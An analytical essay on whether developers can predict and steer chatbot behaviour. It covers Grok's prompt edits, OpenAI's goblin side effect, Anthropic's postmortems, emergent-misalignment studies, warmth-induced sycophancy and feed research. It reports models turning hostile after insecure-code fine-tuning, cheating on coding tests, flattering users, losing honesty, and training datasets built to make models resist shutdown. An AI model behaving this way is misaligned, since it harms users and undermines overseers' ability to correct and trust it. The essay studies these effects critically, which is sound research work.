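A company controls a chatbot if its stated rules and reviews decide how the chatbot answers, but if one owner's complaint is enough to override them, he controls it instead. xAI's rules called for truth-seeking and neutrality, so an overnight change that matched Musk's opinion was effective steering by him but questionable steering by the company. Reviews meant to stop employees from acting alone would do little to restrain Musk, because he is their employer.

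Former employees later described the same problem. One said Musk was trying to make Grok more unhinged because he regarded safety as a kind of censorship, according to a February 2026 report by the Greek site Liberal.gr, which cited TechCrunch and The Verge. Former employees may have grievances, and Musk attributed that month's departures to a reorganization. But by then Grok had generated more than a million sexualized images, some of them of real women and minors. xAI first responded by temporarily restricting image generation through @grok to paying users, according to Futurism's *Elon Musk Just Made a Small Change That Speaks Volumes*. Fewer people could then make such images, but the restriction did not change what Grok would make for paying users.

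Musk doesn't think that prompts can solve his problem. In July 2025 he blamed the internet for containing far more left-wing than right-wing nonsense, which implies that xAI would have to change what Grok learns from. Later versions differ in ways that a file of prompts can't show. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), simulated users with different politics discussed abortion with two releases of Grok. For strongly liberal users, the average position in Grok's answers went from 9.24 on the study's scale with Grok 3 in February 2026 to 4.41 with Grok 4.3 in July. For moderately liberal users, it was 5.05 both times. Each average comes from a few dozen answers, because both versions often declined to take a position.

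### Accident, rogue employee or overshoot

The three common explanations for these incidents are that xAI made a mistake, that an employee acted alone, and that the company was steering Grok on purpose and went further than it meant to. These explanations can overlap, since an employee acting alone can also go further than intended, and an accident can make a deliberate policy worse.

| Incident | Best-supported explanation | What remains unknown |
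|---|---|---|
| February instruction on Musk and Trump | A deliberate edit by someone at xAI | Whether that person acted alone |
| May edit on South Africa | A deliberate edit that overshot | Who made it, and whether anyone asked for it |
| Answers on the weekend of July 5–6 | Intended steering that overshot | Whether xAI had also changed the training |
| Posts of July 7–8 | An accident, on top of intended steering | How much the weekend's changes contributed |

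The February edit worked as written, and users discovered it because xAI let them see the prompt. The May edit made Grok bring up South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, including one with a picture of a dog, though whoever wrote it presumably wanted Grok to take a position only when the subject came up. If the edit had worked as intended, it might have lasted much longer, so outsiders probably know more about clumsy edits than about competent ones.

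Many people suspected that Musk had made the May change himself, because it was made at night and he had often promoted the same claims. The timing is poor evidence, since the company's engineers work at night. Both edits served Musk's reputation or opinions, which is more suggestive. But an employee who wanted to please him could have learned his opinions from his posts and acted without an order. The public record would be the same in either case, so only internal messages could show whether there was an order.

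An accident is the most plausible trigger for the July 7–8 posts. They appeared less than 48 hours before xAI launched Grok 4, and the company gained nothing from them. But somebody at xAI had written those instructions, and the company kept part of the same policy afterward. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims, but now only if they rested on "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims."

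### What became of the May promises

xAI did publish its prompts, which is why outsiders could test them and notice the July edits. The record was incomplete, however. The line about not being afraid to offend people does not appear anywhere in the published history, as Willison found in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and he recommended that new ones appear there automatically.

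Even automatic publication might have missed the fault if it had copied only the stored prompt. In July, code added the extra instructions afterwards, so the public file differed from the text Grok received. This may also be why the promised review did not help. xAI could have had someone approve every edit to the prompt, as it promised, and still had the July incident, because a software update can change the prompt indirectly. To prevent the incident, the company would have had to check the complete text just before it reached the model and test @grok again after any change to the code that assembles that text.

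The monitoring team is harder to excuse. The faulty code went live at 8 a.m. Warsaw time, and Polish users were soon getting obscene replies about their politicians. xAI says its staff noticed the problem on the morning of July 8, California time. Even if they noticed as late as noon, they left the account running for more than three hours afterward. X users had also been the first to spot the February and May edits, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

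After the July incident, xAI said it had added more monitoring systems and pre-release checks. It did not say why the ones it promised in May had failed.

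## Whether the effects of training and product changes can be predicted

Grok's failures came mostly from its prompts, but the claim of a widening gap is mainly about training. In training, a developer changes the network itself and then has to find out what else has changed. The best-documented unexpected effect of training is a trivial one, the spread of the word "goblin" through OpenAI's models.

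### The goblin case

One of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT was called Nerdy. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that when the company trained its models to adopt this personality, it unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures.

OpenAI first measured the result in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. Staff were checking the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%, but the company did not find this alarming.

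A few months later, staff and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI looked at where the goblins were. Nerdy supplied 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin," so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many as the average response without it:

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI then took answers that its models had written during reinforcement learning and compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the answers that mentioned these creatures tended to get a higher reward for the Nerdy style.

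This explained the goblins in Nerdy answers but not those in other answers, because OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as goblin mentions rose during training in answers with that prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. To use invented numbers, if mentions rose from 1% to 4% of Nerdy answers, they might rise from 0.01% to 0.04% of other answers, which few users would notice.

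OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. A reward signal favors a playful style.
2. Some of the answers that earn the reward contain a creature word.
3. Reinforcement learning makes that word more common in the answers the model writes during training.
4. OpenAI reuses some of these answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. A model that learns from the examples uses the word more readily, and its own answers can supply more examples.

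The fourth step matters most for prediction, since a reused answer can carry a habit into training that has nothing to do with the personality that first earned the reward. In GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins, and then raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, although it never launched with a Nerdy personality. OpenAI resorted to instructing Codex, its programming tool, to leave such creatures out unless they were unambiguously relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction.

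The case supports the first premise of the widening-gap argument, that a small change can alter behavior the developer didn't mean to affect. The evidence for the exact mechanism is weaker, because OpenAI does not report training a second model without the Nerdy reward, and some other part of training could have raised both rates.

### Failures without new training

Even when nobody has retrained a chatbot, users often say it has gotten worse. Claude's users complained in August 2025 and again in March 2026, and both times Anthropic traced the problem to something outside the trained network.

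Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs in the systems that run Claude. From August 5, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. A second bug, introduced on August 25, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

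The third bug sometimes dropped the most probable next token. Engineers had worked around a similar fault in December 2024. In August they fixed what they believed was its cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper error in the software that prepares Claude's code for Google's chips. Whether that error appeared depended on what the chip had computed just before and on whether debugging tools were running.

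Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so the complaints looked like random variation.

The second post-mortem, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, appeared in April 2026 and covers three changes to the company's programming tool:

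- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because some users faced very long waits. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence, so it expected the effect and misjudged what users would prefer. It restored the old default on April 7.
- On March 26, it released an update that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, and Claude went on working without a record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Human reviewers, automated reviews and several kinds of test all missed the bug.
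- On April 16, it added a length limit to the system prompt: 25 words between uses of tools, and 100 words for a final response unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal tests had found no loss of quality.

Engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on April 20.

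A 3-point loss is easy to miss. Suppose a new instruction lowers the share of programming tasks a model solves from 80% to 77%. If each version attempts 100 separate tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, twice the actual drop. Each version would need about 1,500 tasks for the drop to be twice the standard error, although giving both versions the same tasks would reduce that number.

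Evidence from outside Anthropic supports the users' complaints better than it supports the company's list of causes. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. A Reddit user also claimed that the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them.

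| Case | What the company changed | Type of effect | Why it reached users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | A reward for one personality | Training | Nobody had thought to check for creature words |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Several training changes together | Training | No launch test for sycophancy; managers overruled testers |
| Length limit | The system prompt | Prompt | The first tests were too narrow |
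| Less reasoning by default | A product setting | Expected trade-off | Anthropic misjudged users' preferences |
| Deleted reasoning | Product code | Software fault | The bug affected only sessions that had been idle |
| Three bugs of 2025 | Routing, server settings and code | Software fault | Evaluations were too insensitive |

Only the training effects bear directly on the claim that developers are losing the ability to predict what training does. Four of Anthropic's six problems were the kind of software fault that any large online service can have. Facebook's demotion system, for example, failed in 2021. These faults are evidence about how well developers detect problems. Once engineers found the code that deleted old reasoning, they could explain exactly why Claude seemed forgetful.

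The length limit is a harder case because its effect depended on what the model had learned about short answers. But Anthropic could at least delete that line and test the prompt again.

### Emergent misalignment

Company incidents are poor experiments because several things usually change at once. Researchers can instead train two copies of a model on data that differ in only one respect. In the best-known experiment of this kind, in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on coding answers that contained security holes. The models then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment.

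The effect depended on what the insecure code implied. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that models trained on secure code did not become hostile, nor did models trained on insecure code presented as teaching material. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the original result. Its partial explanation is that a model can learn to misbehave on the narrow task alone, but general misbehavior is a more stable and efficient solution for the network.

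The best-known rates overstate how often this happens. Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out that the original researchers got misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions they had picked because the answers were interesting, but 6% of the time on 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They had the models complete 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. One model completed this sentence by ending the friendship when it had been trained on secure code, and by describing confronting the person with a gun when it had been trained on insecure code. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if its insecure version scored significantly worse than its secure version, so that any damage from ordinary fine-tuning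 would not count.

GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the 12 open models, only two became misaligned in both of their training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The correlation between model size and the severity of misalignment was 0.67. This is some of the best evidence that the problem could grow, because developers' main models may be large enough to be susceptible. But two models is a small number, and the problem was often avoidable. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping the training early prevented it and kept at least 90% of the improvement at the narrow task.

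*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect is highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. At first, a few well-behaved examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately. But when the researchers removed a superficial difference between the good and bad examples without changing their meaning, models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and recovery.

Fragile behavior may still be predictable. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment can be predicted. They ran 822 real user prompts through models before any harmful training, recorded the models' internal activity, and calculated how far each prompt's activity lay from the average for the harmful training data. Prompts closer to that average tended to get more malicious answers after training. The rank correlation between distance and maliciousness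 averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activity recorded before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the answers would be afterward.

The figure of −0.73 somewhat overstates how well the method predicts. Li and colleagues correlated averages for groups of up to 20 prompts, which hides unexpected results on individual prompts, and they reported the network layer with the best correlation for each model. Their method also starts from data already known to be harmful and predicts where the damage will appear, whereas in the goblin case OpenAI did not know its reward was teaching the model anything unwanted.

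### Training for warmth

Training a chatbot to be friendlier is less obviously risky than training it on insecure code, and many developers do it deliberately. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the side effects in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one more warmly without altering its content. Then they fine-tuned five models on the rewritten responses and gave the original and fine-tuned models the same questions.

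The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four sets of questions. Their error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After allowing for differences between models and tasks, the average increase was 7.4 points. It reached 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. When the user stated a wrong belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

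Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as the originals or better. Shorter answers explained little of the effect. Asking for warmth in a system prompt produced similar errors, but smaller and less consistent ones.

The warm models scored about the same as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. A developer relying on those tests would have seen little wrong, as OpenAI saw little wrong with its GPT-4o update in April 2025.

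But Ibrahim and colleagues had a reason to expect the loss of accuracy. People often soften the truth to preserve a relationship, and they reasoned that a model that learned warm language from human writing would pick up that habit too. So people can predict some side effects by considering what usually accompanies a trait in human writing, even if nobody can calculate them from the network.

The experiment may not reflect how commercial models are trained and used. Developers may use more sophisticated training that rewards warmth and accuracy together, and users may seldom combine an emotional disclosure, a false belief and a factual question in one message. The researchers measured accuracy after two passes through the data, beyond which more training added little warmth, so the results don't show whether less warmth training would be safer.

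### How far a trained habit spreads

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that resembles the goblin case. They trained small open models to use the word "goblin" in every answer, each under a different system prompt, and then tested them under other prompts. They did the same with sycophancy, shorter reasoning and cheating on coding tests. With four behaviors, 15 prompts and two starting models, they had 120 fine-tuned models to compare.

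They measured how closely a habit stayed tied to its original prompt:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

If a model mentions goblins in 90% of answers under its training prompt and 80% under the other prompts, narrowness is only 10 points, because the habit is almost as common under the other prompts. If the rate under the other prompts is 5%, narrowness is 85 points.

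Before training, the researchers also measured how much adding each prompt changed the model's internal activity. Prompts that changed it little, such as one telling the model that it was a helpful assistant, tended to produce habits that spread, while unusual prompts, which changed it more, tended to keep a habit contained. The correlation between the size of the change and how contained the habit stayed was 0.72 for one starting model and 0.59 for the other, so the size of the change accounts for roughly half of the variation in the first and a third in the second.

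Earlier training also mattered. When a model had already learned the goblin habit without a system prompt, learning it again under other prompts reduced average narrowness from 63.5 to 4.8. Commercial models go through many stages of training, so a developer that tests each stage separately could miss interactions between them.

Zhao and colleagues also show why an instruction like the one in Codex may not fully fix a problem. They trained a model to accept harmful requests, and it still accepted 26.2% of them when a system prompt told it to refuse. Before that training, the model accepted none.

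Developers may be able to limit a side effect of training even when they cannot predict it. The researchers got their most practical result by adding a penalty during reinforcement learning that discouraged the model from changing its usual persona. Without the penalty, models learned to cheat in 42% to 55% of cases. With it, they cheated in at most 0.2% of cases under every prompt tested, and they kept the gains in accuracy.

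### Whether experts can foresee side effects

A more serious version of the goblin problem has already reached customers. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on data meant to teach business skills, and found after the model's release that the data had made it less honest. The company changed its training for Opus 4.8 as a result.

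Ye and colleagues built an automated search to find many more examples of this kind. It produced datasets of about 150 questions and answers that looked like ordinary training material but pushed a small model toward one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or answering as if it lived in the nineteenth century. The final collection contains 6,575 datasets, and 72% of them had the intended effect on all five other models the researchers tried.

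Machine-learning researchers then looked at 64 of the datasets and predicted which of eight behaviors each would cause. An answer counted as correct if the dataset caused the chosen behavior. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were correct in 63% of trials. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because most datasets caused several of the behaviors. A leading language model scored 86%.

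These scores overstate how well the experts and the model predicted. About 67% of the datasets made a model more likely to resist shutdown, so a participant who gave that answer every time would have beaten the experts. When only the behavior that the search targeted counts as correct, the experts were right 21% of the time and the language model 57%, against 12.5% for random guessing.

Experts may predict the effects of a developer's real training data better than they did in this experiment, because the researchers had searched for surprising datasets, many of the effects were modest, and some did not reappear when the model was trained again. The experiment still weakens the idea that prediction must get worse as training becomes more complicated, since a developer can have a language model make the predictions, though larger models were not reliably better at it. Forecasting tools are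 also still rough. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicted that one preference would appear in 23.2% of answers, but it appeared in 63.4%, and *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) says its forecasts cannot yet reliably guide the choice of training data.

### More failures or better detection

The gap may appear to be widening only because people now see more of the failures. OpenAI has a figure for goblins in November 2025 because one researcher asked for it. Without that request, the model would have had the same habit, but OpenAI would have recorded no rise until at least GPT-5.4. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it did not usually share so much technical detail about its infrastructure, so it may not have publicly described earlier bugs of the same sort.

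This reply works well against arguments based on incident counts. But it cannot show that prediction is improving, because better detection would hide an improvement as easily as a decline.

A second reply is that finding causes is itself progress. OpenAI says the goblin investigation gave its researchers new tools for auditing a model's behavior. Anthropic later asked its models to review the code for the update that deleted old reasoning, and Opus 4.7 found the bug, though Opus 4.6 did not. Facebook's engineers, by comparison, spent months looking for the cause of their ranking fault.

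Explaining a fault is much easier than predicting it, though. By the time OpenAI started its investigation, it had a word to search for. Before training, it would have had to consider every word and trait that a playful style might produce. Dishonesty is harder still, because developers can't find it by searching for a list of words. The explanation also came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training.

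An explanation becomes more convincing when it leads to a correct prediction. If OpenAI is right about the goblins, a model trained entirely after the repair should mention them about as often as models did before GPT-5.1. That result would still leave some doubt about the Nerdy reward's role, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words at the same time. To separate their effects, it would have to train otherwise identical models, each with only one of the changes, which is much cheaper with small models than with large ones.

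### Data that would show a trend

To find out whether the gap is widening, a developer would have to write down before each update how much it expects each of a fixed list of behaviors to change, and measure the same behaviors afterward. One way to score the forecasts is:

share predicted = 1 − Σ(actual change − forecast change)² / Σ(actual change)²

Suppose four behaviors change by 10, 2, 0 and −4 points after the developer forecast changes of 8, 0, 0 and 0. The squared errors add up to 24 and the squared changes to 120, so the forecast accounted for 80% of the total squared change. If that share fell over several years of updates, the widening-gap argument would be right.

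A developer could also keep its share at 80% while making changes twice as large, which would double its errors. Users would face more surprises even though the developer understood training as well as before. People who say the gap is widening sometimes seem to mean this, and their complaint is as much about how much developers change at once as about how well they predict the effects.

The series would have to include uneventful updates and have a rule for handling new tests. If a developer adds a test for creature words in 2026 and finds a surprise, its record looks worse only because it tested for more things. Running each new test on saved copies of older models would correct for this.

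No such series seems to be public. OpenAI's goblin counts cover several versions of its models, but they track only a few words, and OpenAI made no forecast. Published rates of emergent misalignment are hard to combine into a series because they vary so much with the questions asked. The original rates, for example, were 6% on one set of questions and 20% on another. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of misaligned behavior separately and pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless one. Later results would be easier to compare if other researchers did the same.

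Public lists of incidents are even less suitable. The OECD's AI incident monitor includes an entry, *Study Finds Warmer AI Chatbots Make More Mistakes and Spread Misinformation* (2026), that classifies the Oxford warmth experiment itself as an incident or hazard, although the researchers had made the warm models for their own study. More research would therefore raise the count even if products caused no more harm.

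The dataset collection from Ye and colleagues could show whether forecasters improve from year to year, but its examples are synthetic and it is far smaller than commercial training sets. Only developers can supply evidence from commercial training. They already measure many behaviors before a launch and keep older versions of their models, so they would mainly need to add dated forecasts. A comparison with feeds would need the same records from the platforms, because Facebook's few known forecasts from 2018 are not enough to set a baseline.

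## Whether readable outputs make chatbots easier to steer

OpenAI could count how often ChatGPT mentioned goblins because its answers are text. A developer can search answers for a word, compare them with a written rule, or have another model grade thousands of them. The fault in a feed may be which posts appear, in what order and how often, even if each post is acceptable. If readable answers let developers find faults sooner, chatbots should be easier to steer than feeds, even when their owners have the same skill and motives.

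### Screenshots, standards and graders

When someone posts a screenshot of a chatbot's bad answer, other people can check it, as Simon Willison did with Grok's searches for Musk's opinions. Nobody else can reproduce a screenshot of a recommender feed, because it shows only what one account received at one moment, and no other account has the same history on the platform.

But a screenshot doesn't show how common a fault is. If a service wrote a billion answers a day and one in 10,000 was terrible, users would receive 100,000 terrible answers a day, more than enough to produce many screenshots.

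A written standard such as OpenAI's Model Spec makes it easier to say that a chatbot's answer is wrong. No single post could violate Facebook's 2018 aim of encouraging meaningful interaction. A critic needed figures about millions of people's interactions to support a claim that the feed had failed, and only Facebook had those figures.

Rules about single answers help less when the problem is one of degree. Comforting a worried user is usually fine, and a rule against flattery doesn't specify how much comfort is too much over a hundred conversations. To deal with this, Cheng and colleagues compared chatbots' answers with human advice. On 3,027 personal questions, the chatbots used indirect, hedging language in 87% of answers, compared with 20% for people. They accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90% of answers, compared with 60% for people. The researchers don't treat the human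 answers as correct, so these figures show a large difference in manner but not where sycophancy begins.

They used GPT-4o to grade the answers, and checked it by having three people label 750 examples. The model agreed with the majority of the three more than 83% of the time. That is accurate enough to detect a gap like 87% to 20%, but not to track a rare fault. Suppose a grader mislabels 17% of answers, whether they are flattering or not. If 5% of answers are really flattering, the grader will report

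0.05 × 0.83 + 0.95 × 0.17 ≈ 20%

If the true rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the reported rate rises only to about 24%. A developer that knows its grader's error rates can correct for them, but those rates may change when a new model writes in a different style. Counting words avoids this problem, but someone has to think of which words to count.

Graders can also compare many companies' models. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on how much they tried to form a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings or showing a personal interest. Each model answered the same 100 prompts. On a 1-to-10 scale, scores rose by 0.95 points a year. Comparing feeds this way would be much harder for outsiders, because they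 can't give 100 feeds the same users and the same stock of posts.

### What it took to measure feeds

Outside researchers have found faults in feeds, but they needed a baseline for comparison. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's ranking with a feed that put the newest posts first. The ranking amplified emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political posts it selected. When the researchers instead ranked posts by what users said they wanted, angry and partisan content fell, but people may also have seen more posts that agreed with them, a fault that could go unnoticed.

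Measuring how X's ranking affected people's opinions took still more work. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed in the summer of 2023 and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the study. Several hundred of them also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed, which gave the researchers 268,532 posts from each.

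Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. A user who compared 100 posts from each would see a difference of two or three posts on average, but chance alone would typically change that difference by about five. The drop in posts from news organizations, from 26.7% to 11.3%, was easier to notice. So even in a feed, users can sometimes spot a large change in the mix, but they would have had no way of knowing how it affected their opinions.

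Earlier experiments suggested that feed algorithms had very little effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. These users saw quite different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change, according to Gauthier and colleagues.

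Among 3,759 people who had been using X's algorithm, turning it off also had no detectable effect on attitudes. But among 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, turning the algorithm on made views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). For example, 25.2% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one.

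The likely explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. Those who switched to it began following more conservative activists, whose posts they would still see in a chronological feed. By the end of the study, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. The 2020 experiments could therefore have missed an effect from years earlier, when their participants first used a ranked feed. This explanation isn't certain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have reacted differently to the algorithm for reasons the researchers couldn't measure.

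Another group studied X without changing whole feeds, using a browser extension to move posts up or down if they expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes. This affected how people felt about the other party. Researchers can therefore measure what feeds do to people, but the work is slow and expensive. The results of the experiment that changed whole feeds on X appeared in February 2026, two and a half years after it was run. By then X had switched to its Grok-based ranking, so the system the researchers had measured no longer existed.

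### Harms outside the conversation

Developers can read a chatbot's answers and still not see how they affect users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a live experiment on advice about personal conflicts. Participants who received sycophantic answers rated themselves 1.06 points more in the right on the study's scale and 0.51 points less likely to make amends.

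These participants had read every word of the flattering answers, yet they rated them 0.38 points higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were more willing to use it again. A researcher could have identified the flattery in the transcripts, but not the harm, which would be an apology that somebody never made. The experiment measured what people intended to do, and some may have apologized anyway.

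Dependence is harder to see in transcripts because it develops over many conversations. To study it, Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues and surveyed over 4,000 users in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional cues. A developer that graded a random sample of conversations would mostly see other users asking for help with tasks such as spreadsheets and homework.

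The second study was a randomized trial, which MIT Media Lab says was meant to identify the effects of particular features of ChatGPT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice for four weeks, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They found no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

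The trial's first version, from March 2025, drew attention for a different result, that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. And since everyone in the trial used a chatbot, it can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

It could also have missed small effects. With two groups of about 327 people each, the smallest difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

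2.8 × √(2 / 327) ≈ 0.22 standard deviations

Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would help, but an effect of 0.05 would probably still go undetected. An effect that small could matter for a product with hundreds of millions of users, especially if most of it fell on a few of those users.

A trial at the University of British Columbia had better comparison groups. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, the trial assigned 300 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting another student, talking to a friendly chatbot or writing one sentence in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other groups, so the chatbot did no obvious harm but helped no more than the journal.

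The same laboratory followed more than 2,000 people for a year. Those who increased their chatbot use were slightly more isolated later, and those who became more isolated went on to use chatbots slightly more. One of the researchers, Dunigan Folk, warned against calling this a spiral, because something else in people's lives could have caused both changes. By contrast, in an earlier one-week experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who sent more messages to a chatbot had a larger drop in loneliness. That result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and, as in the year-long study, participants chose how much to use the chatbot.

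### What a month of warmth did

Kirk and colleagues came closest to linking a readable feature of answers to a slow effect on users. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behavior in one direction. They varied its strength to make five versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal (−1) to intensely friendly (+1). 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

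After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Yet people's sadness when conversations ended grew each week, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. After a month, these versions had produced no measurable improvement in emotional or social health. Developers commonly collect preferences for training by asking users after one conversation. If they had chosen between these models that way, they would have overestimated how much people would like the relationship-seeking versions.

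About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependence. Some people would show this pattern by chance, so the difference between groups is more informative. Roughly one more person in every 23 showed it with the relationship-seeking versions than with the colder ones. Among people who used a relationship-seeking version and also discussed emotional subjects, one more in every 11 showed it than among people who did neither.

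The strongest attachment came from a moderately friendly version, with the steering vector at +0.5. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was equivalent to +0.28. If their results also hold for commercial models, which are much larger than Llama, developers can run a month-long trial to find out how much warmth encourages dependence, then use a grader to measure the warmth of each new version in hours. A feed's owner can do something similar when it knows which kinds of post cause harm, as Facebook did with deep reshares. But the owner also has to check how those posts are distributed among users, because the same posts can make up very different feeds.

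### Answers that differ by user or by model

Memory and personalization weaken the advantage of readable answers, because two people can ask the same question and receive different replies. In the Meta study of 14 models, adding a short profile of the user made every model agree inappropriately more often. A tester who opens a new account sees replies unaffected by such a profile. Chatbot conversations are also private, whereas most social media posts are visible to many people.

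Personalization doesn't always have large effects on users. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, some chatbots remembered earlier conversations. Participants clearly noticed this, but memory had no detectable effect on how engaging they found the model or on their emotional health. It did make them see the chatbot as slightly more like a friend and slightly more conscious.

A more gradual effect could make competing chatbots diverge politically. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, suggest that Democrats and Republicans may choose different chatbots. Developers would then train each chatbot on its own users' reactions, making it more partisan and attracting even more partisan users. In an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and Democrats were more likely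 to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid for accurate answers.

To test the training step, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on simulated feedback, one from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other from an audience that was 90% Republican. They then asked both copies 160 survey questions that neither had seen in training. The two copies of a small Qwen model chose different answers to 40.9% of the questions, compared with 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. For each model, the difference went in the expected political direction in all five runs, which would happen by chance one time in 32.

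These figures come from deliberately strong training on questions that divide the parties. With weaker training, the Qwen copies disagreed on only 3.1% of questions and the Mistral copies on 3.8%. Developers could prevent most of the effect by combining feedback from all users. In a smaller Qwen model, this cut disagreement from 31.9% to 3.8%. Some of the remaining disagreement was probably random variation between training runs.

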